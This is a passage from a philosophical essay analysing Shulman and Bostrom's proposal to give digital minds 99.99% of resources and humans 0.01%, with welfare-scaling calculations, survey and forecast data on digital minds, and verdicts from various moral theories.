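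A further objection is that intensities may not be comparable between minds. Economists describe a person's preferences with numbers called utilities, which they can infer from her choices, including choices between gambles. Multiplying all her utilities by 1,000 leaves every choice the same. So they show how strongly she wants one thing compared with another, but not whether she wants anything 1,000 times as strongly as someone else does. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions, the best policy maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, but his theorem does not set the weights.

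Shulman and Bostrom discuss two ways to choose them:

- Giving each agent's preferences an equal say would mostly rule out minds with superhumanly strong preferences, but it could give a thermostat as much weight as a person.
- Setting the weights by bargaining power would protect humans only while they were strong, and would give nothing to those who cannot bargain.

A hedonist can answer that a pleasure has a definite intensity even if no one can infer it from choices, but she still has to measure that intensity. Uploads might provide some evidence. An upload who remembers ordinary human pleasures could try a newly designed one and report how many hours of the old kind she would give up for an hour of the new. The change might distort her memory or standards, but people already make rough comparisons like this within their own lives.

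### Bigger minds

Suppose a mind with compute c has welfare k × c^α, where k and α (alpha) are constants. Doubling a mind's compute then doubles its welfare if α = 1, less than doubles it if α is below 1, and more than doubles it if α is above 1.

A total budget of C, split into equal minds of size c, pays for C/c of them. Their combined welfare is

(C/c) × k × c^α = k × C × c^(α−1)

If α is below 1, the exponent α − 1 is negative, so the total rises as the minds get smaller. If α is above 1, the total rises as they get larger and is highest when one mind gets the whole budget. If α is exactly 1, size makes no difference. The table shows the total for a budget of a million units, with k set to 1.

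| How the budget is split | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mind | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 1,000 minds | about 32,000 | 1 million | about 32 million |
| 1 million minds | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

The gains in the α = 0.5 column cannot continue indefinitely as minds get smaller. If smaller minds were always better, the ideal would be to divide a computer into units too simple to be minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare scales this way, insects may already far exceed humans in total capacity for welfare. Many theories of consciousness, taken literally, allow extremely simple systems to be slightly conscious. Bostrom and Shulman think that those theories or interpretations could be wrong, and that a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation.

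A mind probably needs some compute just to keep going before it gets any welfare, much as Parfit noted that a human life uses up resources before it becomes worth living. Call this overhead m, so that a mind's welfare is k × (c − m)^α. The best size is the one with the most welfare per unit of compute. At that size, one more unit added to a mind brings exactly as much as the average unit already in it, which works out as

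c = m / (1 − α)

The best size for each mind is twice the overhead at α = 0.5 and ten times at α = 0.9, whatever the budget. With m = 1 and α = 0.5, each mind should get 2 units, and its welfare is then k. A budget of 1,000 units supports 500 such minds, and a budget of 2,000 supports 1,000, which doubles total welfare.

As long as the best size for a mind stays fixed, total welfare is therefore proportional to the budget, because designers can keep adding minds of that size without raising the welfare of any one mind. In the same example, a single mind that received all 1,000 units would have a welfare of only about 32k, compared with a total of 500k for the 500 smaller minds.

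When α is above 1, welfare grows faster than computing power. At α = 1.5, for example, doubling the computing budget of a single giant mind multiplies its welfare by about 2.8. But signals take time to cross a large machine, so beyond some size a mind has to think more slowly or split into parts that hardly communicate. Physics therefore probably limits how large a mind can usefully be, though the limit may be very high. Once the budget exceeds what one mind of that size can use, building more minds of the same size produces the most welfare, and the total again grows in proportion to computing power.

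These calculations support Shulman and Bostrom's assumption of proportional growth quite well for total welfare. Proportional growth would not require digital minds' feelings to be comparable with human ones, since a second identical mind adds as much welfare as the first, whatever the unit.

### What existing minds can gain

Digital welfare grows in proportion to computing power only if new minds may be created. If the 500 minds in the last example already exist and nobody may add more, doubling the budget gives each of them 4 units instead of 2 and raises total welfare by about 73%. Ten times the original budget raises it a little more than fourfold. If that larger budget were instead used to add 4,500 minds, with 2 units for each mind, total welfare would rise tenfold.

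Digital minds' gains from more computing power level off much as human gains do, and for existing minds they could stop quite early. Suppose there are ten billion digital minds, each uses 20 watts at normal speed, and none can usefully run more than a million times faster. At top speed each would use 20 megawatts. Together they would use about half a billionth of the Sun's output, and more power would not usefully speed them up. Using all of the Sun's output would take about 2 × 10^19 minds at top speed, or two billion times as many.

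Existing minds could instead use their surplus to grow, or save energy to live longer. At α = 0.5, a mind much larger than its overhead needs far more than twice as much compute to double its welfare. If a mind used a fixed amount of energy for each year it lived through and valued every year equally, its welfare would grow in proportion to its energy. With the mild curvature of 0.26 that health economists use for human lives, doubling its energy would raise its welfare by about 67%. If a mind's copies counted as its own continued life, it could use any amount of surplus, but that assumption is as doubtful for digital minds as it is for uploads.

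Much therefore depends on whether it is good to add happy lives. Someone who thinks so has reason to give digital minds almost everything, since more resources could always create more of them. Someone who cares only about minds that will exist anyway could satisfy ten billion digital minds almost completely with a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, and leave the rest to humans or unused. On this second view, giving humans 10% of resources would barely reduce the digital minds' welfare, so proportional growth is no longer a reason against doing it.

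Shulman and Bostrom hold that this disagreement stops mattering once super-beneficiaries exist. They are correct if enormous numbers of them already exist, because 2 × 10^19 minds could use all the sunlight there is. Their view is much less clearly correct if humans settle the division while there are only a few billion such minds. For a person who gives no weight to creating new lives, the right split depends heavily on when the minds are counted, and digital minds that can copy themselves could change the count within weeks.

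### What experts expect

In a survey in February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked how quickly digital welfare might grow. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds; 18 specialists in AI research and policy; 7 professional forecasters; 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They gave numerical forecasts and written reasons. For the questions about growth, Caviola and Saad told them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to count only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

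Respondents estimated how many years it would take, after the first digital mind, for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

| Capacity equal to that of | Median estimate | Average, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

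The averages are much higher because a few people expected growth to take centuries or longer. Together, the medians imply that the population's capacity would double about every three and a half months for nine years.

Welfare capacity is how much a mind could benefit or suffer, so these figures don't measure how well its life would go. The 52 people who answered a question about digital minds' overall welfare after ten years rated it on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the average was 4.4, and 20% expected welfare to be negative. Optimists thought companies might design minds to enjoy their work, since contented minds could be more productive and easier to sell. Pessimists pointed to training, which relies on rewards and penalties that might hurt.

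A few respondents suggested that the rewards and penalties that matter for welfare might occur only during training. In that case, running a trained mind on more machines would add very little digital welfare, which would instead grow with the compute that companies used for training. Most disagreed, and the median respondent expected only 10% of digital welfare to occur before release.

These forecasts are poor evidence that welfare grows in proportion to compute, since some respondents assumed it. They divided the available compute by what one mind would need, which they put at about 10^15 operations per second based on the human brain, so a trillion minds would need 10^27. Their other reasons for expecting fast growth, such as the ease of copying and a large stock of chips ready to run the first successful design, support a large number of minds rather than welfare proportional to compute.

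### Doubts about super-beneficiaries

Respondents were much less convinced that individual minds would have enormous capacities. Caviola and Saad asked what share of digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the average was 23%.

Some respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years, or that companies would want to when many small systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. Others thought that welfare would grow more slowly than computing power, because a more powerful mind might only make finer distinctions between similar feelings. Some questioned whether "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Respondents who thought such minds more plausible mentioned fast hardware and utilitarians who might build them on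 purpose. A few thought the question was all or nothing, since even a handful of these minds could outweigh everyone else.

This scepticism counts against Policy C less than it seems to, because the survey used "super-beneficiary" differently from Shulman and Bostrom. A mind with exactly a human's capacity for welfare that lives on a thousandth of the resources is a super-beneficiary in their sense, but falls far below the survey's threshold. The respondents who thought welfare grows more slowly than computing power were describing an α below 1, which means small minds produce more welfare per unit of computing power than large ones.

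### How many digital minds?

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, tried to count minds without deciding whether they have welfare. He defined a digital mind by five traits that anyone could observe:

- consistent goals
- a stable personality
- the ability to act in an open-ended environment
- the ability to learn and change
- flexible intelligence

A system does not need all five, and Shiller allows that something could have these traits without feeling anything.

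His first method starts from demand. He considered possible uses, such as virtual friends, tutors, robot pets, game characters, office workers and researchers, and forecast how many people or companies would adopt each. His second method starts from supply. He estimated the world's total capacity in AI chips, guessed what fraction would run digital minds, and divided that capacity by the compute one mind needs. The last column below uses his moderate forecast for chips and assumes that 0.01% of capacity runs minds as small as Llama-2 7B, a fairly small language model from 2023.

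| Year | By use, median | By use, average | By use, high estimate | By compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion | about 2.3 billion |

The high estimate is the sum of the 97.5th-percentile forecasts for each use, so it represents a future in which every use is unusually popular. In 2050, the average is about nine times the median because a few unlikely scenarios contain huge numbers of workers or of simulated people living in virtual worlds.

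Estimates based on compute vary far more than the table suggests. If each mind needs as much compute as a human brain, Shiller's scenarios for 2050 range from about 1,000 minds, if chip capacity grows slowly and 0.001% of it runs digital minds, to about 300 billion, if it grows very fast and 10% does. A trillion such minds would need about 30 times his moderate estimate of all AI chip capacity in 2050. If each mind needed only as much compute as Llama-2 7B, a trillion would need about 4% of that capacity. The respondents who expected a trillion humans' worth of welfare capacity within ten years were therefore assuming either far more chips or minds much more efficient than brains.

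Shiller suggests that the parts of a brain that matter for having a mind might need a tenth as much compute as the whole brain, or less. The cerebellum contains a large fraction of a brain's neurons but seems largely irrelevant to having a mind, and people born with only one half of the cortex can function normally. A tenfold reduction in compute per mind would multiply the number of minds by ten without changing how that number grows with compute.

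Counting individuals is also a poor guide to welfare. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so a billion of them would have as much active time in total as about 36 million minds running nonstop. He also scores each kind of system on how fully it has the five traits, adding up the points for each trait and squaring the sum. A system with 10 points counts for about twice as much as one with 7. He squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce one another, but there is no evidence that welfare rises in the same way. It is also uncertain what counts as an individual. One model on one group of chips may hold conversations for a hundred virtual friends, and Shiller counts them as a hundred individuals because users see them that way.

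Shiller finds that demand will probably limit the number of digital minds well before compute does. People want only so many friends, tutors and secretaries, so the number of social minds depends on the number of humans. Research could use far more compute, but he doubts that the systems doing it will need to be much like minds. Extra hardware might then slightly improve one assistant's answers instead of supporting another digital mind.

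Even his high estimate of 91 billion minds is tiny compared with the number the Sun could power. At 20 watts each, they would use about 1.8 terawatts, less than a tenth of the energy humanity uses today. Giving digital minds 99.99% of everything would produce welfare on the scale Shulman and Bostrom describe only if somebody created far more minds than humans need for their services, for the sake of the good lives those minds would have.

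## Human values that always call for more

A person who creates good lives for their own sake never has enough resources, because she could always create more. Shulman and Bostrom treat this as the total utilitarian's outlook and contrast it with "an ordinary human perspective", from which Policy C is at least 90% as good as having everything. But ordinary people want more than their own comfort. Some want descendants, converts or knowledge without end, and a curve relating happiness to income leaves out these desires.

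Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, make a claim close to Shulman and Bostrom's but limit it more carefully. They say that a small fraction of a vastly larger economy could nearly max out "many values that have diminishing returns in resources". For example, 5% of an economy 50 to 75 times the 2017 size could pay everyone $40,000 a year, as could 0.01% of an economy about 25,000 to 38,000 times the 2017 size. For these values, having a share above zero matters most. For a value that grows in proportion to resources, going from 0% to 0.1% achieves very little, and going from 0.1% to 10% achieves 99 times as much.

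Growing wealth could make the linear values more important, because rich people have already met most of their other wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that the values that remain may be selfish or pointless as well as generous. Someone might want to collect as many galaxies as possible, or keep building shrines to herself while knowing that they benefit nobody.

It is unclear how many people have linear wants. Someone with a linear wish for descendants should give up a guaranteed thousand descendants for a 1-in-500 chance of a million, because the gamble gives her 2,000 on average. Few people would take that gamble. Many wishes may seem endless only because nobody has come close to satisfying them.

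### Which aims have no limit?

Impartial altruists want as much welfare as possible, whoever has it. Leaving humans only 0.01% of resources barely hinders that aim, because digital minds produce welfare with the rest. This split suits impartial altruists better than it suits others with unlimited aims, provided that the digital minds live well.

People who want humanity to know as much as possible also do quite well. Any number of people can read a proof without using it up, so digital minds could do most of the research and share their results. The aim fails if it requires humans to make the discoveries themselves, or one person to understand everything, which would take a mind that never stopped growing. Similarly, an art lover would have more new music than she could ever hear, but a sculptor who wanted to fill the galaxies with her own work would get only 0.01% of the space.

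Some religious aims, such as keeping a holy site open to pilgrims, are limited. Others are better fulfilled the more believers there are. Digital minds could fulfil these if they came to believe and the religion accepted them, but a faith might hold that software has no soul, or that belief doesn't count if an engineer installed it. Bostrom and Shulman want religious values to have some influence on the future, though they don't say how much.

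They also suggest that the dead could benefit from "more or less accurate replicas of themselves", and that past generations should very plausibly receive more than 1% of humanity's allocation. At 20 watts each, replicas of all 117 billion people who have ever lived would use about 2.3 terawatts. One percent of the human share of the Sun's output is over 100 million times as much.

Re-creating dead people accurately is harder, because most of the information about who they were is lost. Someone who wants to bring back her great-grandmother might run every version that fits the surviving evidence, and each unknown yes-or-no fact doubles the number of versions. With 71 such facts there would be about 2.4 × 10^21 versions, more than the human share of the Sun's output could run at once. Digital minds could help by reconstructing the past more precisely, but they can't recover information that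 no longer exists.

People competing for status can use up any amount of resources without more of them being satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom call pleasure from relative status "structurally scarce", since one person can rise in rank only if another falls. If C reduced everyone's holdings in the same proportion, the richest human would still be the richest. Two rivals who each wanted more galaxy-sized artworks than the other would keep building under either A or C, but would waste fewer resources under C.

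If ten billion humans shared 0.01% of the Sun's output and 2 × 10^19 digital minds shared the rest, each human would have about 200,000 times as much energy as each digital mind. Compared with them, she would still be slower and probably less clever, and more resources would not change that unless she modified her own mind.

### A population that keeps growing

The wish for many descendants is older and more common than the wish for galaxies, and it puts more pressure on a fixed share. Suppose the economy becomes a trillion times larger than today's. Under C, humans would then have 10^8 times today's average consumption each, if their number stayed the same. If their number instead grew by 1% a year, they would use up the whole gain after t years, where

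1.01^t = 10^8

t = ln(10^8) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,850

By then there would be about 8 × 10^17 people, each living at today's average standard. Another century of population growth would cut that standard by almost two-thirds.

Policy A doesn't solve this problem. With all the resources instead of 0.01%, or 10,000 times as much, the same population would return to today's standard after about 2,780 years, only about 925 years later. Settling more of space doesn't solve it either, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume that settlers can reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually overtakes it.

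A fixed share is enough only if something limits reproduction. People may limit it themselves, since the world's population now grows by slightly less than 1% a year, and that rate has been falling for decades. But a small group that keeps having large families can eventually outnumber everyone else. A community of one million that grew by 2% a year would reach 8 × 10^17 people in about 1,380 years, even if the rest of the population had stopped growing.

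Shulman and Bostrom would accept limits on reproduction by digital minds, such as bonds or quotas, based on a comparison with humans who could have a baby every few minutes. They add that because digital minds can be copied quickly, a universal safety net needs rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". This implies that ordinary human births would eventually require such rules too.

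The argument for limits is weaker for ordinary humans. Someone who had a baby every few minutes would bankrupt a welfare system almost at once, but a couple's third child adds to a problem that may be a thousand years away, and later generations could deal with it when it gets closer. Enforcing limits on humans is also much uglier. A state can stop a program from copying itself by refusing it hardware, whereas China enforced its one-child policy partly through forced abortions and sterilisations. Still, the two cases differ mostly in timing and method. If humans may limit the growth of digital minds because unlimited growth would ruin everyone else, humans can't claim an unlimited right to grow either.

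A bond seems to suit humans better than a quota. Parents would have to set aside enough from their own part of the human share to give each child a good life, so large families would not draw on their neighbours' resources. But people's ability to have children would then depend on their wealth. Someone who inherited nothing because her ancestors had large families might be unable to have even one child, unless the agreement kept a reserve for first children.

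Someone whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible would give up far more of them by insisting that they have human bodies than by accepting C. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the resources within reach could support about 10^35 biological human lives, or at least 10^58 digital ones. C would leave room for 10^31 biological lives, 0.01% of what A would allow. But the human share under C could support 10^54 digital lives, about 10^19 times as many as A could support in biological form. If she regards every digital mind as a descendant of humanity, C barely conflicts with her aim.

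### Bargains between parties who always want more

Compromises like C work best when one side is easy to satisfy. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that if growing wealth leaves both sides with mainly linear aims, they will usually have little to offer each other.

Suppose one party holds a fraction s of all resources, the other holds the rest, and each uses its share for what it values most. The first achieves s of its best possible outcome and the second achieves 1 − s. By this measure, a transfer helps the receiver exactly as much as it hurts the giver, so it can't make both better off. Giving one party the nearby resources and the other the distant ones doesn't help much either, because a linear aim that ignores location would use both.

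Both can gain only if they find something that serves both aims at once, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. If one group cares only about bliss and another mostly about wisdom, they might build a society whose members are blissful and wise. Suppose a hybrid achieves a fraction h of the best possible outcome on each side's view, and both sides put everything into it. Each side gains only if h is larger than its original share:

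- With an equal split, h has to be above 50%.
- Under C, it has to be above 99.99% for digital minds to benefit, though humans benefit at anything above 0.01%.

Humans could gain up to 10,000-fold from such a deal, while digital minds could improve their outcome by at most about 0.01%. Humans with unlimited aims should look for changes that would take almost nothing from digital minds.

Some religious groups may always want more worship. A week has 10,080 minutes, so one minute of prayer a week would take about 0.0099% of a digital mind's time. If a group gave up resources worth slightly more than that in return, the digital minds could gain from the trade. The group would get almost everything it wants if it cares about how many minds pray, but if it cares about total hours of prayer, it would get no more than it could by using those resources to run full-time worshippers.

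Forethought expects that few uses of resources will serve two linear aims well, because the best use for each aim is likely to be very specific. A mind designed for the greatest possible bliss may have no room for wisdom, and even a small change might make it much less efficient at producing bliss.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to threaten one another, and that reason persists for those who always want more. Someone with limited wants has little to gain from extortion once she has what she needs. Threats work best against people who care about others, because an altruist can be threatened with harm to anyone, while someone who wants to collect galaxies may not mind what happens to strangers.

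Even a few threats could do enormous damage if carried out. Forethought notes that on many moral views bad things count for more than good things, and that some bad things may be much easier to produce than the good things needed to offset them. Suppose humans held 0.01% of resources, and a unit of resources could create 10,000 times as much misery as happiness. Someone who used the entire human share to create suffering minds would then cancel out all the good that digital minds did with the rest. Digital minds would therefore have good reason to insist on inspecting what humans did with even a tiny share.

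Threats can cause losses even if nobody carries them out. Forethought points out that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could end up handing most of their resources to people without such scruples. A law against extortion could be a remedy, but it is unclear whether everyone would agree to one or whether it would last. People who expect to profit from threats would presumably vote against it.

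The measures Shulman and Bostrom want against the mass production of misery would also help against threats to produce it, because a person can't credibly threaten to do something the authorities would prevent.

### Goods that many people want a little

People with unlimited selfish wants may still share weaker wishes for the world, and together those wishes can have a large effect. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person benefits whether or not she helps pay for it, so each would prefer that others pay.

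In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves ("self-sims") or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people ("consensium"). Each person values both linearly, but she values her own self-sims a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium and doesn't care about anyone else's self-sims.

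If each decides alone, everyone chooses self-sims, and each person gets one galaxy of what she likes best. If they all agree to make consensium, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, which is worth a thousand galaxies of self-sims to her. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by her own standard, without having become less selfish. By comparison, a hybrid good can at most double what each of two equal parties achieves.

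A second example adds ordinary needs such as food and shelter, which have sharply diminishing returns. There is $100 trillion to spend, and each person values self-sims five billion times as much as consensium.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | the rest | $0 |
| Ten billion people with no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
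| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If ten billion people agree to fund consensium together, each dollar one person gives up comes with a dollar from everyone else, for a total of ten billion dollars. That is enough to outweigh her strong preference for self-sims, though it would not be with fewer than five billion people. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, as long as people have some way to act together.

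Collective funding is difficult because each person would prefer to keep her self-sims while everyone else pays. Forethought tests a contract in which people pay only if at least 90% sign. Among 1,000 people who value consensium 1% as much as self-sims, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. Among 100 million people who value it 0.001% as much, the contract succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signer would get about $900 of benefit for $1. People who can edit their own minds might even make themselves stop caring about consensium to avoid being asked to contribute. Forethought concludes that taxes are the most promising solution, as they are for public goods today.

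It also discusses a more speculative route called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains vast numbers of beings who reason alike, a person who funds shared goods has evidence that the others are doing so too, even though she can never contact them. This would give her, or a dictator, a reason to contribute without any contract or tax. But the argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, under which an act can be worth doing because it is evidence that others are doing the same.

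The results also depend on how people spend. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If that habit lasts, making consensium effectively cheaper won't lead them to spend more on it. People may also agree on the wrong things, and Forethought gives excessive punishment of wrongdoers as an example. It also notes that nationalists who care about their own country 100 times as much as about consensium would do better to cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

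The first example can also test Policy C, although Forethought doesn't use it this way. Suppose digital minds receive 99.99% of the million galaxies and live lives that these people count as consensium. Each person would have only 0.0001 of a galaxy for self-sims, but would value the digital minds' 999,900 galaxies as much as 999.9 galaxies of self-sims. Policy A would be worth 1,000 galaxies of self-sims to each person if everyone cooperated and 1 if nobody did. So people with mostly selfish, unlimited wants could find C almost as good as the best version of A and far better than the worst, because C would commit the resources without having to solve the free-rider problem.

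Whether a small share is enough for people whose values always call for more depends on how many people would otherwise share the resources. If one person could own all million galaxies, keeping them all would be worth a million units of value to her. Giving digital minds 99.99% of them would be worth only about 1,000, assuming she has some weak wish for good lives elsewhere. Without that wish, any of these people would get only 0.01% of what she wanted.

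### When the 99.99% serves altruists

Human altruists can endorse C for a similar reason, without a bargain. Someone who wants more good lives should not mind digital minds owning the resources if they use them to live well. She gets nearly all of what she wants without controlling those resources, and her part of the human share adds a little more.

If digital minds feel nothing, she gets no benefit, and if they mostly suffer, the result is seriously bad for her. Haggstrom raises the even bleaker possibility that every conscious life contains more suffering than pleasure. He finds this hard to rule out, because evolution may have misled people about how happy they are. An altruist who believed it would want no minds at all, and C would be almost as bad for her as B.

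An altruist might also care about a particular kind of good life. Forethought suggests that humans may especially value the well-being of minds like their own, even if very different minds could have more joy or freedom for the same resources. An altruist who feels this way might regard galaxies filled with very different minds as mostly wasted, however happy those minds were. Even two hedonists could disagree about what pleasure is, or about which size and type of brain produces it most efficiently, and each might see little value in the other's ideal future.

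Finally, digital minds might not use their share to produce the welfare she wants. They would produce it if they spent the share on their own enjoyment, but not if they collected galaxies or built monuments. Forethought guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear aims as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand overall were this sort of altruist, altruists would make up only about 1% of those with linear aims. If digital minds have a similar mixture of motives, most of the 99.99% could go to projects that benefit nobody. Designers could make digital minds care about welfare, or the agreement could require them to spend a minimum fraction on good lives. Digital minds could reasonably object to that requirement unless humans accepted the same rule for their own share.

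## How many moral theories approve the split

The split has so far been judged mainly by two standards, total utilitarianism and an ordinary human standpoint that Shulman and Bostrom describe only loosely. Many people hold neither. Some care about how well the average life goes, some only about people who already exist, and some mainly about the worst off.

Under several of these views, the answer depends on whether digital minds already exist. If they do, they have claims like anyone else, and under Policy A they lose their hardware and die. If they don't, the choice of policy determines whether they ever live, and theories differ on whether a life that never happens is a loss. The verdicts below assume ten billion humans and, unless stated otherwise, 2 × 10^19 digital minds, the number that could run at top speed on the Sun's output. They also assume that these minds live well.

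### Averages and critical levels

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total welfare divided by the number of lives. Under C there is one human for every two billion digital minds, so humans barely affect the average, and B and C score almost the same. A scores higher than both if a human who shares in everything lives better than a typical digital mind. For example, if human lives under A rate 90 and digital lives rate 80, A scores highest, however many good digital lives it prevents. If digital lives rate 100, B and C score higher than A. If the digital minds already exist and nobody adds more, the number of lives is the same under every policy, so the average view ranks the policies as the total view does, and C scores about 99.99%.

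Parfit discussed a well-known objection to this view, which is that the value of having a child would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. If they were happier than anyone can be now, every new life lowers the average. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the view behaves differently when there is a very large population that our choices cannot affect. Suppose N individuals have an average welfare of a, and we add n minds with welfare w. The average changes by

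n(w − a) / (N + n)

If N is far larger than n, this is close to n(w − a)/N. Each new mind then adds a fixed amount if its welfare is above a and subtracts one if it is below. If the unaffected population includes every animal that has ever lived, a is probably low, so almost any good digital life would be an improvement.

Critical-level views use the same kind of formula, adding up w − c for every life, where c is some positive level of welfare. If digital lives are above c, the scores are close to the total view's. If they are below c, both B and C are worse than an empty universe, and A is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that happy but very short digital lives could count as negative on these views.

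Suppose c is ten years of happy life. A computer that runs one mind for a calendar year at 1,000 times normal speed produces a life of 1,000 happy years, which counts for 990 after subtracting c. If the computer instead starts a fresh copy for every hour of experience, it produces about 8.8 million one-hour lives. These contain the same total happiness but count for about minus 88 million, because c is subtracted from each life.

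If the digital minds already exist, a critical-level theory subtracts c for each of them under every policy, so c cannot change the ranking and C scores about 99.99%. The main objection to critical levels is that they imply a life can be good for the person living it and still make the world worse. They even imply that adding enough mildly happy people could be worse than adding a few tortured ones.

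### Views that count only some people

Strict person-affecting views follow the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". Before digital minds exist, the policies score the same on these views as they do from the human standpoint. A gets 100%, B gets zero, and C gets 90% if Shulman and Bostrom are right about human gains.

But A may not be possible on these terms, because the wealth it gives humans comes largely from the work of digital minds. If humans refuse to create them, and machines without welfare cannot do the same work, the economy will be far smaller. In an economy a million times today's size, C gives each human 100 times today's average, so someone who cares only about existing people could easily prefer C to a world without digital minds.

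Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict view gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, since our choices affect who will be born. This also weakens the protection a strict view gives humans. If digital minds crowded humans out 200 years from now, the people who suffered would exist because of our choices, so on a strict view there would be nothing wrong with B.

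Strict views also have trouble giving scores at all. If a world of humans is exactly as good as the same world plus one happy digital mind, then making that mind happier produces a world better than the first, although nobody in the first world has gained anything. To avoid this, someone who holds a strict view has to deny that the worlds can be compared. Weaker versions only give extra weight to existing people. In the earlier example of a millionfold economy, that weight would have to be about 100,000 for C to be the best division.

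Once digital minds exist, they count as fully as humans. If there are 2 × 10^19 of them, B is best and C scores about 99.99% as high. If there are only ten billion, they can use so few resources that C beats B by keeping humans alive, and giving humans a larger share would be better still.

Asymmetric views add that creating a miserable life is bad, though creating a happy one is not good. If one digital mind in a million had a life worse than nothing, there would be 2 × 10^13 such minds, or 2,000 for every human. On these views the happy lives cannot make up for them, so A is best by a wide margin. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a version that requires only that total future welfare stay above zero. Good digital lives can then offset bad ones, and C easily meets this requirement.

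The first version is hard to apply to any risky choice. Thomas explains why the asymmetry is difficult to reconcile with expected value theory, which weighs each possible result by its probability. Suppose a child has a 99.9% chance of a happy life and a 0.1% chance of a miserable one. If only the misery counts, the expected value of having the child is negative, so nobody should have children. The asymmetry makes no difference for digital minds that already exist, but it matters as soon as they start copying themselves.

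### Priority, equality and having enough

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In a common version, the value of an outcome is the sum of the square roots of everyone's welfare. Before digital minds exist, this view does very little to protect humans. Suppose the resources that support one human with a welfare of 1 could support ten digital minds with a welfare of 100 each. Replacing the human would multiply total welfare by 1,000 and prioritarian value by 100. B therefore remains the best policy, with C about 0.01% behind.

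When the digital minds already exist, giving priority to the worse off helps humans a little more. If each digital mind has 100 times a human's welfare, an extra unit of welfare counts ten times as much when a human gets it. This raises the best amount for each human in the earlier calculation from a thousandth of today's average consumption to a hundredth, which is still too little to live on.

The square root also makes Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. One life with a welfare of 100 has a value of 10, while a hundred lives with a welfare of 1 have a combined value of 100. A prioritarian of this kind would fill the universe with barely happy minds even when that produced less total welfare.

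For egalitarians, gaps between individuals are bad in themselves. The verdict on C depends on how they measure the gaps:

- If they compare individuals in pairs, the chance that a random pair under C contains one human and one digital mind is about one in a billion. C then looks almost as equal as B.
- If they compare groups, C may look terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a future in which some beings live short biological lives while others live extraordinarily long digital ones, and they say it could be a moral catastrophe if inequality is intrinsically bad.
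- If they want equal resources per head, humans should get half when there are ten billion digital minds and about 0.00000005% when there are 2 × 10^19. A share of 0.01% is right only if there are about 10,000 digital minds per human.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that various egalitarian theories behave like prioritarian ones when the background population is large enough, which would put B and C close together again. The standard objection to valuing equality is that destroying what the better off have would count as an improvement in one respect, even if nobody gained.

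On sufficiency views, all that matters is that everyone has enough. In one version, the goal is to minimize the total amount by which individuals fall below a threshold. If digital minds already exist, only C can bring this total to zero, since A leaves digital minds with nothing and B leaves humans with nothing. If they don't exist yet, A can also bring it to zero, and so can B if humanity shrinks gradually without anyone going short.

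C passes only if the economy grows so large that C gives everyone enough. If "enough" means ten times today's average consumption, the economy has to be 100,000 times its present size. Even then, on this view, C is acceptable but no better than any other split that gives everyone enough. Many people find this hard to accept, since it implies that a world where everyone barely reaches the threshold is no worse than paradise.

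### Treating humans as a group

Most theories that look only at welfare approve of replacing a happy human with ten much happier digital minds. Repeating the replacement eventually leaves no humans. In 2024 the philosopher Frank Hong proposed group prioritarianism, which is meant to block this conclusion while still valuing only welfare. It applies the prioritarian idea to groups, so the better off a group is in total, the less its further gains count.

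Let x be the human share of resources, and let digital minds get k times as much welfare as humans from each unit. With square roots, the value of an outcome is

√(k(1 − x)) + √x

which is greatest when

x = 1 / (1 + k)

At k = 1,000, the ideal human share is about 0.1%. At k = 10,000, it is about 0.01%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom chose. If the formula uses logarithms instead of square roots, the ideal is an equal split, and human extinction counts as infinitely bad.

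The square-root version gives C only weak support, because it ranks C barely above human extinction (B). At k = 1,000, if the ideal split scores 100%, C scores 99.98%, B scores 99.95% and A scores about 3%. The formula also assumes that human welfare doubles whenever human resources double. If human welfare grew with the square root of resources instead, and humans with all the resources still had a thousandth of the welfare digital minds could have, the ideal human share would be about 0.4%.

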